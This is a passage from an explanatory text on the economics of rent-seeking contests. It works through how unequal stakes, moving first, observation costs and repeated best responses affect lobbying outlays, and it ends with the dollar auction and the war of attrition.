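When the favourite's stake rises from 400 to 900, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less. When the underdog's stake rises from 100 to 200, both spend more. The favourite's own stake has not changed, so it spends the extra 24.9 entirely in response to the underdog's higher spending. When the underdog's stake falls, both spend less.

The best way to restrain spending in an unequal contest is therefore to reduce what the underdog stands to gain, although this also makes the outcome more lopsided. Reducing what the favourite stands to gain also lowers total spending and makes the outcome more even, but it leads the underdog to spend more.

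### Does inequality lower total spending?

Surveys of the field often state that inequality between rivals reduces spending. In the usual account, the underdog sees little chance of winning and spends less, which allows the favourite to spend less too. Drugov and Ryvkin call this the discouragement effect and show that it depends on what one holds fixed when making the players unequal.

In the lottery contest, total spending is half the harmonic mean of the stakes, an average that lies closer to the smaller stake. The table starts from two equal stakes of 100 and makes them unequal in four ways.

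| Stakes | What stays fixed | Outlays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| 150 and 50 | The sum of the stakes | 28.1 and 9.4 | 37.5 |
| 100 and 50 | The higher stake | 22.2 and 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 150 and 75 | The harmonic mean | 33.3 and 16.7 | 50 |
| 200 and 100 | The lower stake | 44.4 and 22.2 | 66.7 |

Total spending is higher in the last row because the average stake has risen; the inequality itself lowers spending. Drugov and Ryvkin separate the two changes. Raising both stakes from 100 to 150 would increase the total from 50 to 75. Changing them to 200 and 100, which keeps the average at 150, would then reduce the total by 8.3 to 66.7.

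I think the most natural comparison holds the sum of the two stakes fixed, and inequality then does lower total spending in the lottery contest. But the usual account is still wrong about the favourite. With stakes of 150 and 50, the favourite spends 28.1, more than the 25 it would spend if both stakes were 100.

The usual account holds much better when the firms differ in effectiveness. Each firm spends Vp(1 − p), so moving away from even chances lowers both firms' spending by the same amount. Drugov and Ryvkin find that, among commonly used models, only this one and its close equivalents match the account exactly.

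They also construct contests in which inequality raises total effort. In one, A's chance of winning is ½ + te₁ − e₂/t, where e₁ and e₂ are the firms' efforts and t measures A's advantage. The value of another unit of effort does not depend on what the rival does, so neither firm can discourage the other. Suppose the prize is 1 and effort e costs 2e², a steeper cost than in their version, so that B still prefers to compete. At t = 1, each firm's effort is 0.25. At t = 1.2, A's rises to 0.30 and B's falls to 0.21. The total rises from 0.50 to 0.508 because multiplying A's return by 1.2 adds more than dividing B's by 1.2 removes. This disproves a general rule that inequality lowers total effort, but the increase is small given that A's chance of winning rises to 0.69.

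The organiser of a contest can offset unequal stakes by changing how much each player's spending counts. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, a review by Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), describes a proposal by Nti to discount the spending of the player with the higher stake. If the ministry counts only a quarter of A's spending when the stakes are 400 and 100, the contest becomes even. A's spending rises from 64 to 100 and B's from 16 to 25. The increase suits an organiser who wants effort, as in a research competition, but it adds to the waste if the spending is wasteful.

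Total spending also omits the loss that occurs when stakes differ and B, the firm that values the licence less, wins it. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues add this misallocation to total spending and find that inequality then no longer lowers the maximum loss. In the lottery contest, a moderate difference in stakes can increase it. Two firms that value the licence at 100 spend 50 in total. If one firm's stake falls to 73, total spending falls to 42.2, but that firm still wins 42 percent of the time, and 27 of value is lost when it does. The expected misallocation is 11.4, which brings the combined loss to 53.6.

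Resale removes the misallocation but can increase spending. Suppose that A's stake is 400 and B's is 100, and that B, if it wins, sells the licence to A for 250, halfway between their values. Winning is then worth 250 to each firm, because B would receive that price and A would avoid paying it. Each firm spends 62.5, so the total loss is 125. Without resale, the total loss would be 140, with 80 in spending and 60 in misallocation. With stakes of 900 and 100, however, resale raises the total loss from 170 to 250. When the firms split the gains from trade equally, resale increases the total loss if one stake is more than five times the other.

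### Weak players who stay out

In a two-player lottery contest, the underdog always spends something, because the favourite's equilibrium spending is always below the underdog's stake. With more players, the weakest may stay out, as the share functions showed. Corchón ranks players by the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of the prize, so a firm that values the licence at 100 but pays double for lobbying is as likely to be excluded as one that values it at 50 and pays the normal price.

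A favourite with a very high stake can drive out a third firm while a second one stays. Two firms that both value the licence at 100 spend 50 between them, so a third firm that values it at 75 can still gain by competing. If one of the two values it at 400 instead, they spend 80, and the third firm stays out. According to Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues, Hillman and Riley used such exits in 1989 to explain why so few groups lobby actively on any one issue.

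Entry can also make the favourite escalate. Among equal players, each additional competitor lowers each player's outlay. But if a second firm with a stake of 100 joins the contest between firms with stakes of 400 and 100, the favourite's outlay rises from 64 to 69.1. The existing underdog cuts its outlay from 16 to 9.9, and the entrant also spends 9.9. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues credit Matros with showing in 2006 that entry can raise individual outlays when stakes differ.

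The slope formula still applies with several rivals if p is the player's chance against all of them together. The favourite with a stake of 400 has a slope of 1.5 against one rival with a stake of 100 and 1.25 against two. As more such rivals join, the slope falls towards 1 but stays above it. But if no player has more than an even chance, everyone spends less when their rivals spend more. When three firms have stakes of 100, 100 and 60, each of the two leaders has a 45 percent chance of winning and a slope of −0.08, so even the leaders give way slightly.

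### All-pay auctions and private stakes

In an all-pay auction, the biggest spender wins for certain. A predictable amount is easy to beat, so both firms randomise. Suppose winning is worth 200 to A and 100 to B, and both know this. A then picks an amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely. B spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks an amount in the same way as A. On average, A spends 50 and B spends 25.

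*Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) gives the general average outlays as V₂/2 for the favourite and V₂²/(2V₁) for the underdog, where V₁ is the favourite's stake and V₂ is the underdog's. The favourite's average outlay therefore depends only on the underdog's stake. When A's stake rises from 100 to 200 and B's stays at 100, A's average outlay stays at 50, B's falls from 50 to 25, and the total falls from 100 to 75. In the lottery contest, the same change raises the total from 50 to 66.7.

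Kirkegaard then supposes that each firm knows its own stake but not its rival's. A's stake lies somewhere between 0 and V₁, and B's lies between 0 and V₂. The two distributions have the same shape, stretched to fit their ranges. Starting from equal ranges, a small increase in V₁ raises the expected outlays of both firms. If every value in each range is equally likely and V₂ is 100, Kirkegaard's formulas give these averages:

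| Top of A's range | A's expected outlay | B's expected outlay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 110 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| 200 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| 400 | 35.6 | 13.3 | 48.9 |

B's average outlay rises until the top of A's range reaches about 141, then falls. It rises at first because B may still value the prize more than A does. When the top of A's range goes from 100 to 110, a firm B that values the prize at 100 raises its outlay from 50 to 52.4, because it can still win if it spends enough. If B values the prize at only 30, it cuts its outlay from 4.5 to 4.2. B's average outlay still rises, because the increases when B's value is high outweigh the cuts when it is low.

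This reversal occurs even if the uncertainty is very small, so the model with known stakes is an unreliable guide to nearly equal rivals. But Kirkegaard's result requires ranges that extend down to zero, and it again depends on what one holds fixed. For example, if A's range grows to 110 while B's shrinks to 90, expected total spending falls from 33.3 to 32.9.

It may also be unclear from costs and stakes which side is stronger. *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2024) studies auctions in which spending changes the value of the prize. If two lobbyists donate to the same candidate, for example, each donation makes the candidate more likely to win office, which makes the candidate's favour more valuable to both lobbyists. In such contests, a player with higher costs and a lower value for the prize can earn more than its rival. Cutting the costs of a player that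 looks weaker can even leave it worse off.

### Which results survive other kinds of noise

Outside the all-pay auction, luck affects who wins, and the lottery contest assumes one particular kind of luck. Dixit (1987) showed that under two standard formulas for the chance of winning, favourites spend more when their rival spends more, while underdogs spend less. He used this to study which players would gain by committing to their spending first. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) extends the result to a much larger family of formulas.

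In this family, each contestant's performance is partly random, more effort improves its distribution, and the best performance wins. The main condition is that extra effort improves the chance of beating a high standard, relative to a low one, more for a contestant who is already working hard than for one who is doing little. The lottery contest satisfies this condition, as do most versions of Lazear and Rosen's tournament, in which performance is effort plus a random error.

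As long as both contestants can produce the same range of performances, the favourite's response slopes upward and the underdog's slopes downward in every contest in the family. Changes in the stakes also have effects in the same directions as in the table of stakes. Both contestants work less if the underdog's stake falls, and if the favourite's stake rises, the favourite works more and the underdog less.

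The sizes of these changes differ in other contests. Kirkegaard finds no general rule for whether inequality raises or lowers total effort, and the threshold for an excessive response also varies. In Tullock's contest with r = 0.5 and equal effectiveness, the favourite's response becomes excessive only when the stakes differ by a factor of about 5.8, rather than 3. With equal stakes, the favourite's slope in equilibrium is r(2p − 1)/(1 + r(2p − 1)), which is below 1 at any r. Within Tullock's family, the need for unequal stakes therefore holds more generally than the threefold ratio.

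In *When is a contest "additive"?*, Giebe and Gürtler (2026) work out which contests are strategically equivalent to Lazear and Rosen's tournament. The rate at which effort can replace skill must be the product of one factor that depends only on effort and another that depends only on skill. A contest in which performance equals effort times skill meets this condition, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

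In some contests, a contestant's best effort does not depend on its rival's effort. Suppose each contestant draws its result from either a good or a bad distribution, and effort raises the chance of drawing from the good one. Moving from bad to good improves a contestant's chance of winning by the same amount whichever distribution the rival draws from, so the rival's effort does not change the benefit of the contestant's own. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2015), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, find the same result in a contest to persuade an audience.

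The response can also be reversed, as in one of Kirkegaard's counterexamples, where the favourite works less when the underdog works more. Its success function is Sorokin and Matros's cubic formula with a equal to −1/90, so it is an example of empowerment. For a prize of 1 and a cost equal to the square of effort, a contestant's best effort changes by less than half a percent over the whole range of rival efforts.

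A larger reversal can arise when contestants face different kinds of luck. Suppose firm A is working on a modest improvement to a drug and firm B is attempting a breakthrough. A wins the market only if its improvement succeeds and B's breakthrough fails. If A's chance of success is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, A is the favourite, with a 0.72 chance of winning. Each percentage point that A adds to its chance of success raises its chance of winning by 0.8 points. If B works harder and raises its chance of success to 0.3, each point A adds raises its chance of winning by only 0.7 points, so A has reason to cut back. B, the underdog, has reason to escalate when A becomes more likely to succeed, because B then gains more from its own research.

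Kirkegaard shows that the usual pattern returns if one contestant has a technology that is more productive and more responsive to effort, a stake at least as large as its rival's, and the same costs. In a patent race between firms with different research methods, one therefore has to know both which firm is ahead and how each firm's chance of success depends on its spending.

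## Does it help to spend first?

In a two-player lottery contest with unequal stakes, either firm gains by spending first rather than at the same time as its rival, but both do best when the underdog goes first. So far, each firm has chosen its spending without seeing the other's. Now suppose one firm, the leader, commits to an amount by signing contracts with its lobbyists that it cannot change, and the other, the follower, sees that amount before choosing its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a market in which one firm sets its output before its competitor.

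Dixit (1987, *Strategic Behavior in Contests*) found that a favourite who spends first spends more than it would in the simultaneous-move Nash equilibrium, and an underdog who spends first spends less. This is because the underdog responds to higher spending by cutting its own, while the favourite responds by raising its own.

### Leading with unequal stakes

Suppose the import licence is worth 150 to A and 100 to B. *Stackelberg Rent-Seeking* (Linster, 1993) analysed cases of this kind. If A and B spend at the same time, A spends 36 and B spends 24.

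If A leads with an outlay of x, B's best response brings the total to √(100x). A's expected payoff is therefore

150x/√(100x) − x = 15√x − x,

which is highest at x = 56.25. B then spends 18.75. If B leads with y, A's response brings the total to √(150y), and the same calculation gives 16.67 for B and 33.33 for A.

| | A's outlay | B's outlay | Total | A's chance | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
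| Same time | 36 | 24 | 60 | 0.60 | 54 | 16 |
| A leads | 56.25 | 18.75 | 75 | 0.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| B leads | 33.33 | 16.67 | 50 | 0.67 | 66.67 | 16.67 |

At the Nash outlays, one more unit of spending brings A just what it costs if B's outlay stays the same. But if B sees the extra unit, B cuts its outlay by about 0.17. Each unit B cuts is worth 1.5 to A, so A gains about 0.25 from the first extra unit. B gains by visibly spending less than its Nash outlay of 24. If it spends one unit less, A cuts its outlay by about 0.25, which is worth about 0.17 to B.

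A would rather follow than lead. When A leads, A gains only 2.25 and B loses 9.75. When B leads, A gains 12.67, because A wins more often while spending less, and B gains 0.67.

As long as both firms spend something, their total spending is half the leader's stake. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a reprint of their 1992 comment on Dixit's article, Baik and Shogren (2008) point out that social costs therefore rise if the favourite leads and fall if the underdog does.

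### Driving the rival out

B does best to spend nothing once A has spent 100, the full value of the licence to B. If the licence is worth at least twice as much to A as to B, A does best to spend exactly 100 and win for certain. When it is worth 400 to A, A raises its spending from 64 to 100, and its payoff rises from 256 to 300.

If A's money is also more effective, A can drive B out for less. When both firms value the licence at 100 but A's money counts four times as much as B's, A needs to spend only 25. In general, a favourite that spends first drives the underdog out if its chance of winning would be at least two thirds when both spend at the same time.

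Baik and Shogren's point about waste needs a qualification. With stakes of 400 and 100, A's preemption raises total spending from 80 to 100, but it also removes the chance that B wins the resource despite valuing it less, which was an expected loss of 60. The combined loss therefore falls from 140 to 100. In the lottery contest, preemption lowers this combined loss whenever the stakes differ by more than two to one.

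Even so, A would earn more by letting B, the weaker rival, make a small bid first than by spending enough to guarantee a win. If B leads, it spends 6.25, A responds with 43.75, and A's expected payoff is 306.25.

### Equal rivals

In the lottery contest, neither of two equal players gains by spending first. If both value the licence at 100 and the leader spends 30 instead of 25, the follower barely reacts, and the leader's payoff falls from 25 to 24.8. Dixit showed that small departures from the Nash outlay bring no first-order gain. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proved that larger departures don't help either, as long as each extra unit of spending adds no more impact than the one before, which in Tullock's function means r is at most 1.

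Possajennikov cites an exception found by Baye and Shin, in which a player can gain by committing even against an equal rival if r is above √2 (about 1.41) and no more than 2. Driving the rival out can be profitable at a lower r. At r = 1.2, two equal firms each spend 30 and expect a payoff of 20, but a leader that spends 64 leaves its rival no profitable reply and keeps 36. Checking only small changes around 30 would miss this opportunity, because the follower gives up suddenly rather than gradually. When r is below 1, no leader can drive the follower out completely. In Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier's model, too, whether preemption is possible depends on the technology of rent seeking.

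### More than two players

In a contest with many players, the one that spends first usually spends more than its Nash outlay. Dixit showed that any player will do so if none of its rivals has a better than even chance of winning, because such rivals all spend less when they see the leader spend more.

Among equal players in a lottery contest, a single leader spends enough to give itself an even chance of winning, however many followers there are. If ten firms compete for a licence worth 100, the leader spends 47.2, instead of the 9 it would spend if all ten moved at once, and each follower spends 5.2. The leader's payoff rises from 1 to 2.8, while each follower's falls from 1 to 0.3.

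More complicated orders are harder to solve, because each player must predict how everyone after it will respond. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, works backwards from the final total instead. Suppose three equal players spend one at a time for a prize of 1, and the final total is X. By the best-response condition, the first two must have spent X² between them. For the second player's choice also to be optimal, the first must have spent X²(2X − 1). The first player's own choice is optimal only if 6X² − 6X + 1 = 0, whose relevant root is about 0.789. For a prize of 100, the possible orders give these results:

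| Order of three equal players | Outlays | Total | First mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 22.2, 22.2, 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| One, then two | 37.5, 18.75, 18.75 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Two, then one | 28.1, 28.1, 18.75 | 75 | 9.4 |
| One at a time | 35.9, 26.3, 16.7 | 78.9 | 9.6 |

Hinnosaar proves that among three or more identical players, earlier movers always spend more and earn more than later ones. But when three players move one at a time, the first earns less than it would if everyone spent at once, because the second also spends heavily to discourage the third. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) compares this case with one in which a single leader faces two simultaneous followers. Letting the third player see what the second has spent raises total spending but lowers the leader's spending from 37.5 to 35.9.

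Disclosure can matter more than the number of competitors. Five players who spend one at a time, each seeing what earlier players spent, spend more in total than 24 who spend simultaneously. Hinnosaar concludes that an organiser should publish spending as it happens if it wants more effort, as in a research competition, and keep it hidden if the spending is wasteful, as in lobbying. But this result assumes identical players. If the favourite has 150 at stake and the underdog 100, publishing the underdog's spending before the favourite spends lowers the total from 60 to 50.

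### Who chooses to go first?

Economists once justified simultaneous models by arguing that everyone would race to spend first. Baik and Shogren, and independently Wolfgang Leininger in 1993, let the players choose when to spend. Each firm announces whether it will spend early or late, and then keeps to that date. If they pick the same date, neither sees the other's outlay in time to respond. With stakes of 150 and 100, the expected payoffs of A and B are:

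| | B spends early | B spends late |
|---|---|---|
| A spends early | 54 and 16 | 56.25 and 6.25 |
| A spends late | 66.67 and 16.67 | 54 and 16 |

B, the underdog, should spend early whatever A does, and A, knowing this, should wait. Neither firm would be better off under any other order. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises Leininger's version, in which the weaker player may have a lower stake, less effective spending or both. Total spending is again lower than when both players spend at the same time.

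This agreement depends on the prize being fixed and the players being selfish. In *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010) assume that spending shrinks the prize, so each player's outlay does additional harm to the other. The players may then choose to spend simultaneously, or the favourite may spend first. Even equal rivals usually have a reason to commit to an outlay in advance.

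In Hoffmann and Kolmar (2013), *Distributional Preferences in Probabilistic and Share Contests*, some players dislike unequal divisions of the prize. A favourite that moves first may spend less than its Nash outlay, because a follower that strongly dislikes getting more than its rival will not take advantage of this. This can reverse the rule that the underdog should move first.

### What if the rival cannot see the outlay?

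The main objection to all these results is that a commitment works only if the rival can see it and the leader cannot undo it. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) let the follower see the leader's spending only if the follower pays a fee. They find that any fee, however small, removes all the advantage of leading.

Suppose B expects A to spend 56.25 first. B gains nothing by paying even 0.01 to check, so it spends 18.75 without looking. A's best outlay against 18.75 is then only 34.3, which raises A's payoff from 56.25 to 62.7. B can predict this too, so it won't expect A to spend 56.25. Only the Nash outlays, 36 for A and 24 for B, are consistent with this reasoning. The same outlays result when the firms choose their own dates, even if each can see for free whether the other has already spent.

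A would not make its outlay unpredictable to give B a reason to look, because A has a single best outlay against any given behaviour by B. The result is therefore stronger than earlier findings by Kyle Bagwell and others for games with a limited number of possible moves, where randomising can restore the advantage.

Morgan and Várdy find the opposite when the follower can observe results instead of spending. A long jumper can see how far a rival jumped, but not how hard the rival tried. The distance depends partly on luck, so looking is worthwhile even if the rival's effort is completely predictable, and moving first keeps its value as long as the cost of looking is low enough. In lobbying, a rival may learn that a firm has hired expensive lobbyists, but nobody knows how well they have done until the vote. Morgan and Várdy therefore consider the simultaneous model a good description of many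 legislative contests.

Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, replies that followers seldom face a choice between perfect information and none. A lobby, for example, can hire investigators to uncover some of what a rival is doing, and pay more to learn more. In Pelosse's model, a favourite that moves first can choose randomly between two spending levels, which makes an imprecise report worth buying for the follower if the cost is low enough. The leader then earns more than in the standard model, where observation is free and perfect. The model gives the leader a device for making the random choice, which Pelosse suggests could be a trustworthy third party. A leader without such a device is closer to the one in Morgan and Várdy's model.

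Making spending irreversible is enough to commit A, but not B. If A spends 56.25 first and B responds with 18.75, A would then like to take back about 22, so its commitment holds if the money is already gone. If B spends 16.7 first and A responds with 33.3, B would then like to raise its outlay to 24.4. B's commitment to spend little therefore holds only if a deadline or a spending cap prevents further spending. In contests with many rounds, where players can keep adding to their outlays, a large early outlay is thus easier to make credible than a small one.

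### Leading in the laboratory

Experiments support Dixit's prediction for favourites better than the prediction for three equal players. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than their Nash outlay. Underdogs often chose the best response, and the players used up significantly more of the prize than the Nash prediction.

In *Contests with sequential moves*, Nelson and Ryvkin (2024) had 333 subjects play three-player contests over 25 rounds for a prize of 240 points. When one player spent first and the other two followed, leaders spent 89 points on average, close to the predicted 90, but followers spent 71 each instead of the predicted 45. Across the four possible orders of moves, theory predicts that total spending rises from 160 when everyone moves at once to 189 when players move one at a time, but the observed total fell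 from 255 to 206.

Later movers tended to match what earlier movers spent instead of cutting back, which Nelson and Ryvkin attribute to reciprocity and a dislike of unequal outcomes. When subjects moved one at a time, first movers spent an average of 60 in the last five rounds, compared with the predicted 86. Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that the best amount for these first movers to spend was about 68, given how later movers responded and allowing for some enjoyment of winning itself.

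## What happens when rivals react to each other round after round?

If two firms in a lottery contest keep responding to each other's last outlay, their spending settles at the Nash equilibrium when the larger stake is less than about 5.83 times the smaller, and cycles when the ratio is higher. This result applies to contests that start afresh each period. Rivals can also react to each other within a single contest, either by adding to what they have already spent until one gives up or by fighting a series of battles for one prize. These three processes have different mathematics, and escalation in one doesn't imply escalation in the others.

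### Replying to the rival's last outlay

Suppose A and B compete for a new licence every year. Each year A chooses the best response to what B last spent, and B then chooses the best response to what A spent. Economists call this best-response dynamics. It is myopic because each firm assumes its rival will spend the same amount again.

If the stakes are 400 for A and 100 for B, equilibrium outlays are 64 and 16, and the response slopes are 1.5 and −0.375. If B starts one unit above 16, A spends about 1.5 units more than 64, and B then spends about 0.56 units less than 16. Each full round multiplies B's deviation by the product of the two slopes, here −0.56, so the deviation changes sign and shrinks each time.

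If the larger stake is k times the smaller, the product of the two firms' best-response slopes at equilibrium is −(k − 1)²/(4k). Small deviations from equilibrium shrink if the absolute value of this product is below 1, which requires k² − 6k + 1 < 0, or k below 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83). The condition is the same if the firms choose simultaneously, but a deviation then takes two rounds to pass through both responses.

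| Round | A (stake 400) | B (stake 100) | A (stake 900) | B (stake 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 | | 10 |
| 1 | 69.4 | 13.9 | 84.9 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 17.2 | 73.6 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 15.3 | 92.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 63.0 | 16.4 | 53.5 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 15.8 | 113.3 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 64 | 16 | 81 | 9 |

At a ratio of 9 the product is −1.78, so a deviation of only 1 grows until, in the fifth round, A spends more than the licence is worth to B and B drops out. A has no best response to zero, but if it spends a token 0.01, B replies with 0.99, A with 28.9, B with 24.9 and A with 124.7. B then drops out again, and the cycle restarts. Together the firms spend an average of 60 a round over the cycle, compared with 90 in equilibrium, so instability doesn't necessarily mean more waste.

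The product of the slopes depends only on A's equilibrium chance of winning, so the source of the advantage does not matter here. Adjustment settles if that chance is below about 0.854.

### Cycles and chaos

Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, construct cycles like the one above for ratios of A's stake to B's of 6.25, 10 and 100. B's stake is 100, and it never replies with more than a quarter of that, or 25. When A's stake is 625, A's reply to 25 is 100, which equals B's entire stake. Above a ratio of 6.25, A's replies can therefore drive B out.

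They also report that their simulations converged at every ratio below 6.25, which conflicts with the slope calculation. With stakes of 600 and 100, a ratio of 6, the firms end up alternating between two pairs of outlays instead of converging. A spends 26.3 and B spends 25.0 in one round, then A spends 97.4 and B spends 1.3 in the next.

Economists had already studied the same equations in a market model. If consumers spend a fixed sum on a product, each firm receives a share of that sum equal to its share of total output, just as a player in a lottery contest receives a share of the prize. Cánovas and López Medina (2010), in *Topological Entropy of Cournot-Puu Duopoly*, searched this model for chaos, in which paths that come very close together later separate again, so small differences in starting points make prediction unreliable. They found it only for ratios above about 6.19. Above 6.25,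 nearly all paths end with both firms at zero, because in their version a firm replies to zero output with zero output. Even between 6.19 and 6.25, some ratios lead almost every path into a regular cycle, so an observer would not see the chaos.

Wärneryd (2018), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Contests*, argues that chaotic replies may help explain why spending in repeated experiments often fails to settle. In the basic two-player lottery contest, this explanation applies only when the players are very unequal. Equal players converge quickly. If one spends 1 for a prize of 100, successive replies are 9, 21, 24.8 and 25.0.

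Spending by equal players can still oscillate if their attitudes to each other change. In *Endogenous interdependent preferences in a dynamical contest model*, Cavalli, Gilli and Naimzada let each player put a weight w on the rival's payoff, positive for altruism and negative for spite. For a prize V, the best response to a rival's spending y becomes √(V(1 − w)y) − y. If both weights stay at −0.4, each player spends 35 for a prize of 100, compared with 25 if both weights are zero. In the model, each player revises its weight every round after comparing the two payoffs, so spite can develop from play. As the prize grows, the steady outlays become unstable and persistent oscillations begin. If attitudes were fixed, a larger prize would only scale up every outlay. The model reproduces the general pattern of overbidding and fluctuation in experiments, but Cavalli and colleagues did not design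 it to match particular amounts.

These cycles all require the strong assumption that firms are myopic. A firm that watches its rival alternate between 25 and 1.3 for several years should start to predict the next move.

### More than two players

With many equal players, it matters whether they adjust together or in turn. Suppose all n players start one unit above equilibrium and adjust together. Each player's rivals are then spending n − 1 units too much in total. Near equilibrium, a player changes its outlay by −(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) units for each extra unit its rivals spend, so each player's next outlay is (n − 2)/2 units below equilibrium. *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (Puu, 2008) gives this result for the equivalent market model. With three players, a small deviation halves in size each round. With four, it neither grows nor shrinks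 to a first approximation, and with five it grows by half.

Five firms competing for a prize of 100 should spend 16 each. If they all start at 17 and adjust simultaneously, each spends 14.5, 18.2, 12.5, 20.7, 8.2, 24.5 and 1.0 over the next seven rounds. Total spending falls from 122 in the sixth of those rounds to 5 in the seventh. Spending swings like this because all the firms cut back when their rivals have just spent too much, then all spend more once the prize looks cheap to win.

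Puu blames the instability on constant unit costs, which let every firm expand without limit. If each firm has a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, the equilibrium remains stable.

Taking turns also removes the problem. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* finds that the strict stability condition depends on simultaneous adjustment. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that if one randomly chosen player replies at a time, any number of equal players converge with probability as close to 1 as desired. When all players are equally likely to move, the number of replies needed grows only slightly faster than the number of players.

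Their proof uses a function similar to one in Ewerhart's *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game* (2017). For a prize of 1 and total outlay X, the function is X³/3 minus the sum of the products of every pair of outlays. Setting its derivative with respect to one player's outlay to zero gives that player's best-response condition, X² = Y, where Y is the rivals' total outlay. Each player's best response therefore lowers the function as far as that player can, so outlays cannot cycle when players reply one at a time. When several players reply at once, their combined move can raise the function.

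Unequal firms can also avoid cycles by adjusting gradually. At stakes of 900 and 100, if both firms move only halfway to their best responses each round, small deviations from equilibrium shrink by about 17 percent a round. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) finds that continuous adjustment converges to the unique equilibrium when each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.

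When many firms compete, adjusting spending in small steps does not always prevent chaos. Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021) study firms that change their spending in proportion to the gain from another unit of spending, instead of calculating best responses. They prove that this rule can be chaotic even when the step size is as small as a constant divided by the number of firms.

### The dollar auction

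In all of these examples, a firm that overspends one year can spend less the next. In an auction that Martin Shubik described in 1971, nobody can reduce an earlier bid. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay what they bid. Suppose bids rise by 5 cents at a time, A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents if it stops, but only 5 cents if it bids $1.05 and B then stops.

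A's first 95 cents are a sunk cost, which it must pay whatever it does next. Risking another 10 cents for a chance at the dollar is worthwhile if B is more than 10 percent likely to stop. B then faces the same choice. The calculation is the same when the bids have reached $20, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. The bidding can keep rising even if neither bidder makes the mistake of trying to recover money that is already gone.

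Equilibrium analysis doesn't support the popular conclusion that two sensible people who enter the dollar auction will ruin each other. In one equilibrium, B would answer any bid, A knows this and stays out, and B buys the dollar for 5 cents.

In another equilibrium, bidding does escalate. After A opens with 5 cents, whichever bidder is behind stops with probability 10 percent and otherwise raises its bid by 10 cents. That makes the rival indifferent between stopping and continuing. Together the two bidders spend 95 cents on average, but they have a 35 percent chance of spending more than a dollar and a 12 percent chance of spending more than two. Losses are therefore common, but neither bidder has a negative expected payoff before bidding starts. No equilibrium can give a player one, because the player could decline to bid.

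In Barry O'Neill's 1986 analysis, a known spending limit can end the auction after one bid. Suppose both bidders have $2.50 and each stops if it would gain nothing by continuing. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50. A bidder who has already reached $1.55 would pay only 95 cents more to bid $2.50 and win the dollar, so its threat to do so is credible, and a rival who is further behind should stop. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would be willing to jump to $1.55. The first bidder should therefore open with 60 cents, and the other should stay out.

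The answer is sensitive to the bidders' limits. With limits of $2.85, the same calculation gives an opening bid of 95 cents. The calculation also assumes that each bidder knows the other's limit and trusts the other to reason through the whole sequence. Bidding can escalate if either condition fails.

### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, both sides keep spending for as long as the contest lasts, and the side that holds out longer wins. John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study animals that display at each other until one leaves. It also fits two firms that lose money in a market with room for only one. Unlike in an all-pay auction, the winner spends only as much as the loser was willing to spend.

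Suppose winning is worth 100 to each firm, and each firm spends 1 for every day it stays in the contest. Past spending is sunk, so each day a firm compares the cost of staying one more day with the chance that its rival will quit. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm quits with a probability of about 1 percent a day, which makes the expected gain from waiting equal to its cost. The contest lasts 50 days on average, and the firms' combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. About 37 percent of the time, the contest lasts longer than 50 days and the firms together spend more than the prize is worth.

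In this kind of equilibrium, the rival with more at stake is, oddly, more likely to give up first. If winning is worth 400 to A and 100 to B, A must quit at a rate of 1 percent a day to keep B indifferent, but B must quit at only 0.25 percent a day to keep A indifferent. A therefore gives up first 80 percent of the time. On average, the contest lasts 80 days and costs 160.

There is also an equilibrium in which B quits immediately because it expects A to stay. Something close to this becomes the more plausible outcome if each firm has a little doubt about whether its rival will ever quit. Suppose each firm has a 1 percent chance of being run by an owner who never will. The longer a firm stays in, the more its rival suspects it has such an owner. Because an ordinary A quits more often than an ordinary B, this suspicion grows four times as fast about A as about B. In equilibrium both suspicions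 must reach certainty at the same moment, so the one about B has to start higher. That can happen only if B usually quits at the start, because staying is then strong evidence that its owner will never quit. B therefore quits at once with a probability of 97 percent, and a long and expensive struggle is possible but unlikely.

### Many battles for one prize

A lawsuit may go through several courts, and a party nomination through many state primaries. In these contests, players decide again before each battle how much to spend, as in the annual licence contest, but the winner receives the prize only at the end. Players also look ahead instead of reacting only to what their rivals last spent.

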